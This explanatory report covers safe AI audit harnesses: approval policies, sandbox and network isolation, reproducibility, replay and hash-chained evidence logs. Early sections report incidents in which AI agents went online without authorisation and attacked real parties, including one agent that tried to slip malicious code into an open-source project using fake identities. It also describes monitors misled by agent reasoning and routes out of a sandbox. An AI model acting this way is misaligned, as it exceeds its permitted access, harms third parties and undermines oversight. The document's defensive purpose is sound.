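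Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed. In July it had largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation as the explanation, but it now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. This made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. METR has agreed to conduct an independent investigation.

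The other disclosure, UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

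In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. UK AISI also had no dedicated monitoring of the tests as they ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

These agents could get online without breaking through a barrier, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. An auditor should likewise start offline and get access only to the addresses its task requires.

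### Why the check belongs in the harness

Anthropic's prompt described a closed network, but its models were still able to go online. A rule in a prompt works only if the model interprets it as intended and keeps following it for the whole run. A limit in the harness doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. Prompt rules are still worth writing, though. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were off limits. When its researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

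Inspect can restrict tool calls through an *approval policy*, which assigns an approver to each tool. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, the approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and it returns one of five decisions.

| Decision | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Approve | Runs the call |
| Modify | Runs the call with changed arguments |
| Reject | Blocks the call and gives the model the reason |
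| Escalate | Passes the call to the next approver |
| Terminate | Ends the run |

Suppose the company has given its auditor a copy of some code, and the auditor wants to find every place where it already uses Halden's library. The auditor proposes a shell command that searches the files. It can only write the proposal, and several things have to happen before anything runs:

1. The harness checks that the arguments fit the tool's definition. A malformed call fails before it reaches an approver.
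2. The harness looks for a policy that covers this tool and these arguments. If there isn't one, it rejects the call.
3. The approver receives the call, the message that came with it and the conversation so far, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.approval* sets out. Here the approver is an *allowlist*, a list of permitted commands, containing `ls`, `echo` and `cat`. The search command isn't on the list, so the approver escalates the call to an engineer.
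4. The engineer reads the command and approves it. She could also reject it or end the run, but Inspect doesn't let a human approver edit a call.
5. The harness runs the command with exactly the approved arguments. If an approver has altered the call without declaring a modification, the harness refuses to run it.
6. The output returns to the auditor, and the log keeps both the call and the decision.

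An allowlist has to cover arguments as well as command names. `echo` normally prints text, but adding `>` can make it overwrite a file. `cat` displays any file the current user can read. A rule that checked only the first word of a command would allow both uses.

Petri can apply an approval policy to everything the auditor tries to do. Meridian Labs' *Approvals* explains that a rejected message never reaches the target, and the auditor learns the reason and can try again. The company could use this to block any message that contains a password. Petri's realism filter is also an approver, and it approves the call if it fails to produce a valid score. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is an unconvincing message, but an approver that protects files or a network should reject the call when it fails.

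A model can act as the approver for calls that require judgement, but the agent it supervises may mislead it. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its incidents, the ones that blocked actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Fixed rules are therefore better for limits that should have no exceptions, such as a ban on internet access.

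### What the sandbox has to block

An approver can't foresee everything a command will do, so the command should run in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. UK AISI separates three aspects of isolation: the tools a model may use, the host machine that runs the sandbox, and the network.

The host machine shares files with a sandbox by *mounting* a folder, which makes it available inside the sandbox. Docker, whose software runs many sandboxes, warns that an agent with write access to a mounted folder edits the host's files directly. Docker's alternative is to mount the repository read-only and give the agent a private copy to work on. The agent then can't change the originals, but it can still read them. The software blog Arrange Act Assert points out that the mount covers the whole working folder, including any file of passwords left there.

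The safest network setting is no network access. METR describes a Docker option that removes the sandbox's network interface, but warns that other providers isolate their sandboxes differently. One of them, Daytona, leaves the setting that blocks all network access off by default, according to Meridian Labs. Before the audit, the company should try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks of this kind would have helped expose its own problem sooner. If the auditor needs a particular site, the company can allow only that site. A University of Cambridge guide explains how to do this in Docker's sandboxes, which block and log requests to other sites.

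Some tools also need credentials, such as a password or an access key, which the harness should keep outside the sandbox where possible. Each credential should work for only one service and expire when the run ends, so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless. An auditor can also misuse a key it can't read. For example, Docker's sandboxes can forward a connection to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys, and an auditor with that connection could log in to other machines.

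### Gaps found in October 2026

An action may take a route that neither the policy nor the sandbox covers. UK AISI closed several such gaps in Inspect in October 2026.

Since the release of 6 October, Inspect blocks remote tool servers, which offer tools to a model over the internet, whenever an approval policy is active. The model's provider calls these tools while the model is still writing its answer, so Inspect cannot check the calls. Previously, the tools ran without approval even when the user had set a policy. Three days later, the developers fixed an error that made Inspect run the original call when an approver chose to modify it but supplied no replacement.

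Since 14 October, Inspect has blocked writable host mounts in Docker sandboxes by default. Users who want to let an agent change files on the host must now choose an option labelled unsafe.

The 28 October release changed how Inspect reads files from a Docker sandbox. It previously used a copying function with more rights than the agent had. An agent could therefore replace a log file with a link to a protected file, and the harness would read the protected file when it collected the log. Inspect now reads files with the rights of the sandbox's ordinary user unless the developer asks for more.

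A configuration file wouldn't have revealed any of these problems. The company should update its harness and then test each important limit by attempting the forbidden action, such as writing to a read-only folder or calling a tool that no policy covers.

### Permissions for the Halden audit

The company can keep the auditor's permissions narrow because most of the evidence is in the code the assistant writes. The harness contacts the assistant from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need a network connection to reach it.

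| Permission | Decision | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the assistant and roll back | Allow | Set turn and cost limits |
| Write the system prompt and invent tools | Allow for the invented web shop, but not when testing the finished product | Use standard Petri for the web shop and a real scaffold for the product |
| Write the start of the assistant's answers | Deny | Leave prefilling off |
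| Read company code | Allow for selected copies that an engineer has checked for secrets | Mount only that folder, read-only |
| Run commands | Allow a short list and send everything else to an engineer | Use an approval policy that rejects unmatched calls |
| Change files | Allow in a temporary copy | Delete the sandbox after the run |
| Use the internet | Deny, and install any necessary packages beforehand | Remove the network interface and test the block |
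| Use credentials | Allow one key, for the assistant's service only | Keep it in the harness and let it expire after the run |
| Publish packages, send messages or commit code | Deny | Provide no tool or credentials for it |
| Read answer keys, scoring code or past transcripts | Deny | Store them on another machine under a separate account |
| Inspect activations, fine-tune the assistant or search its training data | Leave out at first, and ask the vendor if the chat results are unclear | Have the vendor run the tests and return the results |

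## Can an audit be run again with the same result?

Suppose the company runs its audit with these permissions and concludes that the assistant favours Halden. The vendor disputes this and asks the company to run the audit again. The company could respond in three ways, and each would support a different claim.

In a *recorded replay*, the harness reruns the original run using the stored model and tool responses instead of making new calls. This shows how the harness got from those responses to the reported score, and an engineer can stop at any step to see what went wrong. It provides no new evidence about the assistant, because if the assistant picked Halden by chance, every replay will repeat that choice.

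In a *live rerun*, the company follows the same procedure with fresh calls. The new transcript will differ from the old one, so a similar result makes it less likely that the finding was a fluke. The number of reruns needed depends on how much the results vary, as the budget calculations showed. But a live rerun repeats any flaw in the procedure, such as a seed instruction that nudges the assistant towards Halden.

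The company could also ask another team to investigate the same question with its own seeds and a different auditor. If that team also finds a preference for Halden, this is the best support for the claim about the assistant, because the two audits are unlikely to share mistakes. A disagreement is harder to interpret, since either team could be wrong.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Random sampling is one reason a live rerun can differ from the original, and two settings help control it. A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it calculates the probability of every possible choice, and the software draws one of them. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a fixed *random seed* makes the software repeat the same sequence of random draws. This seed is unrelated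 to an audit's seed instruction.

Neither setting fixes the probabilities themselves, which can change slightly between two identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

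Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results were identical to the last bit. Many people attribute differences between runs to the processor's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time, but the lab found that this isn't the main cause.

The cause is *batching*, in which a server processes requests from many users together. The server's software divides up the calculations differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The server can therefore add the numbers for the same request in a different order at noon than at midnight, and the user cannot see or control this.

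The resulting differences are tiny, and the most probable token usually stays the same. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may change too.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. It requested 1,000 completions of the same short prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, each 1,000 tokens long, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, all with the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 of the 1,000 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The most common completion appeared only 78 times, so fewer than 8% of pairs were identical.

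The lab then replaced the relevant *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

This consistency makes the server slower. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen-3-8B, the standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option, built on the lab's work, for another open-source model server.

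The logistics company could use such a server for an open-weight auditor or judge. It would also have to keep the same hardware and software versions, because changing either can change the arithmetic. It couldn't do this for the coding assistant, which runs on the vendor's servers, and it may not even be able to set a random seed there. According to UK AISI's *Options*, Inspect can pass a seed to OpenAI, Google, Groq and Mistral but not to Anthropic.

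Temperature zero can also give a misleading picture of the assistant. Suppose that, when the assistant is about to name a library, it gives Halden a probability of 51% and a free alternative 49%. It would pick the two about equally often at the product's normal temperature but Halden nearly every time at temperature zero, so a negligible preference would look like a fixed rule. The company should therefore audit the assistant with the settings its engineers use.

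If every model and tool in the audit were deterministic, the audit would be perfectly repeatable, but the company would learn no more about the assistant from 16 identical runs than from one.

### Recorded replay, step by step

Recorded replay works even when a provider's servers are unpredictable, because the harness doesn't contact them. It takes five steps:

1. During the original audit, the harness saves every request to a model or tool along with the response. It also saves errors and retries, because they affect what happens next.
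2. The harness calculates a key for each request, usually a hash of everything that could affect the response.
3. During the replay, the harness runs its own code again, rebuilds each request and calculates its key.
4. If the record contains that key, the harness returns the stored response.
5. If it doesn't, the harness either stops with an error or makes a live call.

The contents of the cache key determine which requests count as the same. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers, creates its key by hashing the provider, endpoint, model name, authentication header and full request body. Any change to the messages, tools, settings or credentials therefore produces a new key, and an outside reviewer with their own credentials would find no matches. A harness meant for sharing audits should leave credentials out of the hash.

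Inspect's built-in cache can do part of this work. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, the cache key consists of the model's name and address, the message history, the generation settings, the available tools and the repetition number. Without the repetition number, 16 runs of the same scenario could all receive the first run's answer, and the company would count one choice of Halden as 16.

If the company repeats the whole audit the next day with the cache on, each run can get its own earlier answers back. The results will then seem perfectly reproducible, but only because they are a recorded replay, so the cache has to be off for a live rerun. For a replay, the company needs to change the expiry setting, because Inspect discards stored responses after a week by default. It also needs to save the outputs of real tools separately, because the cache holds only model responses.

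When a request has no match, a cache normally makes a live call. This saves money during development, but it is a poor way to check an old report. If the system message includes today's date, for example, the first request in the replay will have no match, so the assistant will answer it live. Its new answer then becomes part of the message history, so later requests won't match either, and the replay becomes a live rerun. To check a report, the harness should stop at the first mismatch and show which part of the request changed. If an engineer continues with live calls, the log should mark the new responses.

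Model names can cause the opposite error, because many are aliases that a provider later points to a newer version. If the company uses an alias, the cache can keep returning the old version's answers after the switch. Dated model names avoid this because each version gets its own cache key.

### Why Petri keys its cache by branch

Rollbacks need special treatment because two identical requests can still need separate answers. Suppose the assistant picks Halden, and the auditor rolls the conversation back and resends the same message to find out whether the choice was chance. An ordinary cache would return the stored answer, and the auditor would conclude that the assistant had picked Halden twice when it had chosen only once.

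Petri avoids this by adding the branch's position to the cache key, as Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.target* explains. The original conversation has an empty path, its first branch has the path "0", and the second branch from that one has the path "0.1". Each branch gets its own answer during the audit and gets that same answer again when the company replays the audit. Meridian Labs added the cache in version 3.0.6, and it can cover the auditor, target, judge and realism filter.

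Petri also uses a form of recorded replay to create a branch. It repeats the stored steps up to the rollback point, then makes live calls. If the program's next step is a different kind from the next one in the record, Petri stops with an error instead of returning the wrong stored result.

### Testing new code on an old run

A full replay can't show whether a fix works if it reuses the faulty component's recorded result. Suppose the auditor was able to overwrite a file with `echo` because the company's allowlist checked only the first word of each command. An engineer writes a stricter rule and wants to test it on the same incident. A live rerun probably wouldn't produce the same command, and a replay of every recorded step would return the old approval without running the new rule.

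*Cut-point replay* runs chosen parts of the program live and takes the other responses from the record. Here, the harness would supply the auditor's original command and run the new rule on it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) introduced a tool that does this. Developers mark each point where an agent calls a model or tool, or decides which step comes next. Chronicle saves the input and output each time a run reaches one of these points, and the developer later chooses which points run live.

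Chronicle finds a stored response by the name of the point and the number of times the run has passed it, without hashing the request. A change to one message therefore doesn't invalidate the stored responses after it. But a stored response may not fit the new request. If an engineer changes the auditor's question about libraries, for example, Chronicle still returns the assistant's answer to the old question.

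Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents, each with a small agent that called a model, then a tool, then the model again. In one, a request to trade about $1,000 of shares led the agent to sell 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. For each incident, they tested the faulty tool, a repaired version and harmless rewordings. The cut-point tests rejected the faulty tool and accepted the others every time. Tests that took every response from the record rejected all the versions, because they never ran the tool's code.

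The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the cut-point tests caught 51 of them. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of them could not be caught with these recordings, because they did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input. Similarly, the company's test would show that the new rule blocks that particular `echo` command, but not that it blocks other ways of overwriting a file.

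The benchmark doesn't show how well the method works with a real model, because all six agents used simulated models that always gave the same answer to the same input. Full replay reproduced every run exactly in 20 repetitions, but the runs had no loops, retries or parallel tool calls. In the cut-point tests, the final model call ran live. A real model could answer that call differently each time, so a test that depended on its wording might pass in one run and fail in another.

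Chronicle detects when a run passes a marked point more or fewer times than before, but not when the same steps happen in a different order. If a developer forgets to mark a call with an unpredictable result, that call runs live without warning.

The company could examine its judge in the same way, by having it score the same recorded conversation several times. Any difference between the scores would then come from the judge. In a complete live rerun, differences could also come from changes in the assistant's behaviour.

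### When replayed tools behave differently

A harness can also replay an agent's recorded actions by running the tools again. The result will match only if the tools start in the same state, including any state that the transcript doesn't show.

In November 2026, Liu and Lu tested whether recorded agent runs give the same result when replayed (*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*). They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents carry out tasks by writing code. From an archive of 147 runs, they took all 71 that had failed and executed the recorded code again without calling a model. They counted a replay as successful only if the printed output, the database changes and the final verdict all matched the original in two separate attempts.

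With the declared settings, including a fixed random seed, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When the researchers also reset the random number generator before every recorded step, 68 passed. Most of the difference came from login tokens, to which AppWorld assigns random expiry times. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed under both conditions. Of the 30 runs with more than one, one passed with the declared settings and 27 with the resets.

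Most of these mismatches did not affect the outcome. When the researchers ignored the printed text and compared only the databases and the verdict, 66 runs passed with the declared settings and 70 with the resets, which narrowed the gap from 26 runs to four. When they compared only the verdict, there was no gap. But in a live audit, the auditor reads the printed text, and even a small difference in it could change the auditor's next question.

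A replay can also pass all these checks and still differ in ways that matter later. Liu and Lu examined one run whose two reconstructions matched in printed output, database contents and verdict. They then sent each reconstruction the same request for a password-reset code. Both returned the same response but stored different codes, because their random number generators were in different states. When the researchers set both generators to the same state, the difference disappeared.

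The same run also had hidden state outside the databases, because AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled login tokens in memory. When the researchers ran the same additional program on both reconstructions, one accepted a token and gained a playlist entry, while the other rejected the token and gained none. An agent continuing from these two points would have faced different conditions, even though the points looked identical.

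Scoring can also interfere with a replay. Exporting the databases after scoring reduced the number of successful replays with resets from 68 to 58, because the scoring code had left the export function pointing at the wrong database for some apps. The original data was intact, so saving it before scoring avoided the problem.

These figures come from one old version of AppWorld and one kind of agent. A check of 12 cases from another benchmark found no mismatches. Resetting the generator before every step is not a general solution, because another program might depend on an uninterrupted sequence of random numbers.

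Standard Petri audits largely avoid the problem because the auditor invents the tool results, so the transcript contains them. If the company adds real tools, it should store their outputs for replay. To resume an audit partway through, it also needs a snapshot of the whole environment, including files, databases, the clock, random number generators and running programs.

### What a live rerun has to hold fixed

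A live rerun is informative only if both runs start from the same conditions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol, DFAH, that requires a record of the case, the model, how the agent accesses the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule, the state of the environment, and the *parser* (the code that extracts a decision from the model's answer). If the tools can change the environment, the harness has to reset it before each run.

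The protocol also distinguishes reruns with live tools from reruns with fixed tool responses. With live tools, a changed result may come from the agent or from new data. Fixed responses rule out new data, but the agent may make a request that has no recorded response, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand how to handle such requests.

Khatchadourian's own experiments show why the record should include the settings that the provider actually received. His logs gave a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models, but the requests had left the setting out, so the models ran at the provider's default. The logs also didn't show when his parser had failed to find a valid decision and filled in the last option on the list instead. Two runs could therefore appear to agree because the parser had failed in both.

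The company should also save the exact files the auditor can read, including any *skills*, which are folders of written instructions that Petri can give to the auditor. In Slater and colleagues' October 2026 study, changing only what the auditor could read moved some scores by several points, so a rerun with the same seed instruction but a newer copy of the repository is a different audit. If the auditor can search the web, the company should save the pages the auditor reads too, because they may change before a rerun.

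The company also has to decide what counts as the same result. Khatchadourian compared 2,957 runs on two invented financial tasks and found that their consistency depended heavily on what he compared. On one task, across all three runs of each case, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

In one of these cases, the agent investigated a negative trade price and chose to quarantine the record in all three runs, but it called a tool to alert a human in only one. Comparing only the decisions would not reveal this difference. On the other task, by contrast, another model used the same sequence of tools but reached different decisions in three of 50 cases.

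The number of runs also affects this kind of comparison. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent runs will all agree about 73% of the time and eight runs about 43% of the time, even though the agent is equally consistent in both experiments. The company should therefore compare auditors over the same number of runs.

To test whether the Halden audit is repeatable, the company should compare the share of runs in which the assistant picks Halden in each scenario, and check separately whether particular examples recur. Requiring identical transcripts would be too strict, because even the same model on the same server produces different text. A matching verdict wouldn't be enough, because a rerun might also conclude that the assistant favours Halden but cite a different project and reason. That would support the general claim but wouldn't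 confirm the example in the original report.

### When a hosted model is no longer available

A live rerun also requires the original models. Once the vendor withdraws the version of the assistant that the company audited, customers can no longer send it new questions. A newer version under the same name is a different target, so if it shows no preference for Halden, the original finding may have been wrong, or the vendor may have fixed the fault.

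Only recorded replay is then possible. The company can still check how the harness reached its score, test a repaired rule on recorded commands, or have a new judge read the old conversations. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* describes the command `inspect score`, which scores an existing log with a different scorer. But nobody can find out what the assistant would have done if the auditor had asked about a third library.

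Losing the auditor model is less serious, because another auditor can investigate the same assistant. The new audit tests the original conclusion, though it doesn't repeat the original procedure. With an open-weight model, the company can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the weights and the software that runs them.

The company therefore has to make enough runs, and save enough detail, before a model disappears. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. The option `--log-model-api` saves all of them. For most major providers, Inspect also records the provider's request numbers, which the company could use to ask about a particular call while the provider still has its records.

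### A manifest for the Halden audit

A *manifest* lists everything another person needs to repeat an audit. Inspect can produce part of it with the command `inspect log export-config`, which reads a finished log and writes the task, models, model roles, generation settings, solver and run settings to a file. Another engineer can start a new audit from that file with `inspect eval --run-config`.

The exported file isn't a complete manifest. It may give the location of a rubric, for example, without preserving the text of the rubric. The company has to store such material alongside it:

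| Item | What the company records for the Halden audit |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether the assistant picks Halden more often than an impartial assistant, and what counts as a pick |
| Seed instructions | The exact text about adding order notifications to the web shop, and every variation |
| Auditor's material | The copied repository files, any skills, and a hash of each file |
| Models | Dated versions and addresses for the auditor, assistant, judge and realism filter, with fallback models off |
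| Assistant's setup | The product version, system prompt, tool definitions and any scaffold |
| Generation settings | The values actually sent, including temperature, random seed, reasoning effort and maximum answer length |
| Petri settings | 30 turns, rollback on, prefilling off, and the threshold for the realism filter |
| Software | Versions of Inspect, Petri and their dependencies, and the sandbox image |
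| Limits and permissions | The budget for each run, the approval policy and the network rules |
| Starting state | A snapshot of files and databases, with the clock and random generators if real tools use them |
| Scoring | The judge's full rubric, the parser and the treatment of missing scores |
| Cache | Off for live reruns. For replays, no expiry and an error when a request has no match |
| Runs | The planned number, and a log of every attempt, including broken ones |
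| Comparison | The share of runs with a Halden pick in each scenario, and the difference that would count as a disagreement |

Fallback models are on the list because Inspect can send a request to another Anthropic model when a safety filter makes the original one refuse. This can keep an audit going, but some answers may then come from a model the company didn't mean to test.

Settings on the second engineer's computer can also change the audit. Inspect automatically reads any `.env` file in the working folder or a folder above it, and values in that file override the task's defaults, so a forgotten `.env` file could replace a default temperature that the manifest relies on. The manifest should state every important value, and the engineer should start the rerun from a clean folder. Options typed on the command line override even the exported configuration.

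After the rerun, the engineer can export the configuration from the new log and compare it with the original line by line. She should also check the hashes of the seed instructions, repository files and rubric. If anything differs, the company can't treat the second audit as a repeat of the first until it knows whether that difference could have affected the result.

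## What must the evidence record contain, and how can tampering be detected?

Another engineer can use the manifest to repeat the Halden audit, but she needs the evidence record to find out what happened in the original runs. The company wrote and stores that record, so it could have changed it. Before the vendor accepts the finding, it should check that the record contains enough evidence to support the finding and that nobody has altered the record.

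### What a checker needs

Someone checking an audit often wants to know whether it followed a rule, for example that an engineer must approve any command outside the allowlist. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible answers: the audit followed the rule, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell from the record. If the record lacks even one field that the rule depends on, such as the engineer's approvals, nobody can tell, even with a log of 10,000 commands.

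For the Halden audit, the record needs at least the following:

| What the record contains | What a checker can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Every input and output, word for word | Whether the auditor mentioned Halden before the assistant did |
| Abandoned branches | Whether the auditor asked nine times and reported only one answer |
| Refused tool calls, with the reasons | Whether the auditor tried to open the answer key |
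| Errors and retries | Whether a run found nothing because it crashed |
| Limits reached | Whether the auditor ran out of turns before asking about libraries |
| Model and software versions | Which version of the assistant the finding applies to |
| The provider's request numbers | Whether the vendor's servers have a matching request |
| The judge's full prompt, answer and scores | Whether the judge used the rubric in the report |
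| Every run, including those that found nothing | Whether the company reported only the runs that suited it |

Refused calls are easy to leave out of the record because they were never carried out. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent drafts an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the email that went out, a checker can't tell whether the agent complied with the policy or found a way around it.

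An empty list of refusals is ambiguous too, because the harness may have refused nothing or failed to record its refusals. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, although they consider the problem unsolved. The company's harness could end each run with a line such as "14 commands proposed, 0 refused".

Separate fields for each kind of information make a long record much easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, planted failures in simulated agent logs and looked for the safety check that had evaluated a dangerous command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of a dedicated field returned only the correct one.

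The request numbers matter because they connect the company's record to one it doesn't control. Since the release of 6 October 2026, UK AISI's Inspect has logged them even for calls whose raw text it doesn't save, but not for requests sent in batches.

### Why the harness should write the record

The harness should copy every message and tool call as it passes between the models, and store the copy outside the sandbox under an account the auditor can't use. The auditor's own report isn't enough, because it may leave something out by mistake or because it followed an instruction in a file it read. The auditor also loses parts of the conversation during compaction and never sees the judge's prompt. If it can write to the log, it can also change earlier entries.

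Harnesses can also have bugs. Until 25 October, if an agent edited a message after sending it to a model, Inspect's log of that model call changed too, according to UK AISI. A reader could then see a different input from the one the model had received. On 28 October, the developers fixed an error that let agent commands bypass the transcript. Another reason to record the harness version is that a checker can then look up which known errors might have affected the log.

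Information that the harness fails to record is hard to recover later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording so that an investigator can tell which agent wrote which part of a text. When they removed all agent identifiers from the text, the method attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% of it correctly. The method can't recover a refused command or a missing approval.

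### How a hash chain exposes a change

A *hash chain* links log entries so that changing one affects every later link. The harness calculates the hash for entry t as

h_t = H(h_(t−1), e_t)

where e_t is the text of the entry, h_(t−1) is the hash of the entry before it, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry has no predecessor, so the harness uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose a run has four entries, and someone later changes the judge's score from 8 to 3. The hashes below are invented and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 hash.

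| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer asks for order notifications | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Assistant imports Halden's library | 40b9 | 40b9 |
| 3 | Judge gives a score of 8 | e25a | 91d3 |
| 4 | Run ends after 30 turns | 0f68 | b7c4 |

A checker recalculates the hashes from the first entry onwards. At entry 3, the changed text gives 91d3, but the log still contains e25a, so the checker finds a mismatch. If the forger replaces e25a with 91d3, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose hash depended on the old value. If the forger replaces that hash too, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, 0f68, would notice the change.

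That final hash is enough to identify the whole log. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that anyone who produced two different logs with the same final hash would also have broken the hash function. If the final hashes match but the logs differ, tracing the logs backwards from the end must lead to a step where two different inputs produced the same output. Nobody is known to have found such a pair for SHA-256.

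### Showing one entry out of a million

A hash chain is inconvenient when the company wants to show the vendor a single entry. To confirm that the entry belongs to the log, the vendor would have to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end, which means seeing all the later entries.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With four entries, the harness first hashes each entry to get a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄. It then calculates H(a₁, a₂) and H(a₃, a₄), and hashes those two together to get the *root*. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the vendor the entry, a₄ and H(a₁, a₂). The vendor hashes the entry to get a₃, calculates H(a₃, a₄), hashes H(a₁, a₂) together with that, and checks that the result matches the root.

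The proof needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 20 levels are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. The company can therefore prove that an entry is among a million with about 20 hashes (640 bytes with SHA-256), without showing the vendor any of the other entries.

This proof shows only that the entry is in the log. Another entry might contradict it, so the vendor should be able to choose which entries to see.

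### What a valid chain can still hide

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) presents a small Python library that writes events from a model's training, testing and use to a hash-chained file. People can add approvals and exceptions to the same file, with their reasons. A verifier recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. The paper explains how to attach the library to common tools but includes no tampering experiment.

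Recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has altered the remaining entries, but it can't confirm on its own that nobody has truncated the log, as Ojewale and colleagues write that it can. If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. The company can guard against this by publishing the latest hash at regular intervals and at the end of the audit. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, so the company could email it to the vendor and keep a signed receipt.

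The chain is also valid if an entry was false from the start, for example if the judge gives a 3 and someone makes the harness write an 8. An outside timestamping authority can help a little by signing the hash together with the current time. The signature proves that the entry existed by then, which rules out a forgery made after a later dispute began, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true. To check that, the vendor could compare the assistant's answers with its own server records and have the judge read the transcript again.

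The owner of a log can also rewrite all of it, since the owner has every entry and can recalculate every hash. The owner can also keep two complete versions and show one to the vendor and the other to a regulator. To prevent this, independent witnesses should receive and sign the latest hash as the log grows, and compare the hashes they have received. One witness is enough to expose a later rewrite if it won't collude with the owner. The vendor suits this role because it would gain nothing by helping the owner exaggerate.

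Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways of placing a hash outside the owner's control. To use a timestamping authority, both sides have to trust it. To use a *transparency log*, a public list designed so that outsiders can detect deletions, they have to agree on which log. A public blockchain doesn't require such an agreement, so it is useful in disputes between organisations with no common intermediary. The researchers accept that the other two may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on an intermediary, and the company and the vendor probably could agree on one.

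### Runs that nobody reports

None of these checks can reveal a run that was left out of the record. Suppose the assistant is impartial and picks Halden's library in 20 of 60 single-choice runs, as expected with three equally good libraries. The company could submit only those 20 runs and five others, all with genuine transcripts and correct hashes, and report that the assistant picks Halden 80% of the time.

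The remedy is for the company to register the runs by sending the vendor a numbered list of all 60, along with a hash of the manifest, before the first run. The harness starts each log with the run's registered number and ends it with a result, even if the run crashed. The vendor can then see which numbers are missing. If three are missing, it can count them as runs in which the assistant didn't pick Halden and check whether the finding still holds.

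Routine cleanup can also remove runs. When Inspect repeats failed evaluations in a set, its `retry_cleanup` option deletes older interrupted logs. This saves space, but the company should turn the option off for an audit, because a run that somebody stopped halfway may have been producing results that weakened the company's case.

Registration doesn't stop the company from trying 30 scenarios in private and registering only the one in which the assistant picked Halden most often. The vendor can check for this because it runs the assistant's servers and can compare the number of requests from the company's account with the number in the logs. When an AI company audits its own model, outsiders have no such records, so a witness would have to watch the audit from the start or run part of it.

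### A tampering experiment

Agent Flight Recorder, published in September 2026, combines these methods. It records what an agent proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. The entries form a hash chain, and every 100 entries form a Merkle tree. The recorder combines each tree's root with the previous one and publishes the result on a blockchain, so that nobody can remove a whole batch without detection.

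Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on a simulated log of 10,000 entries. They made each kind of change at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often the verifier detected it.

| Change | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
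| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

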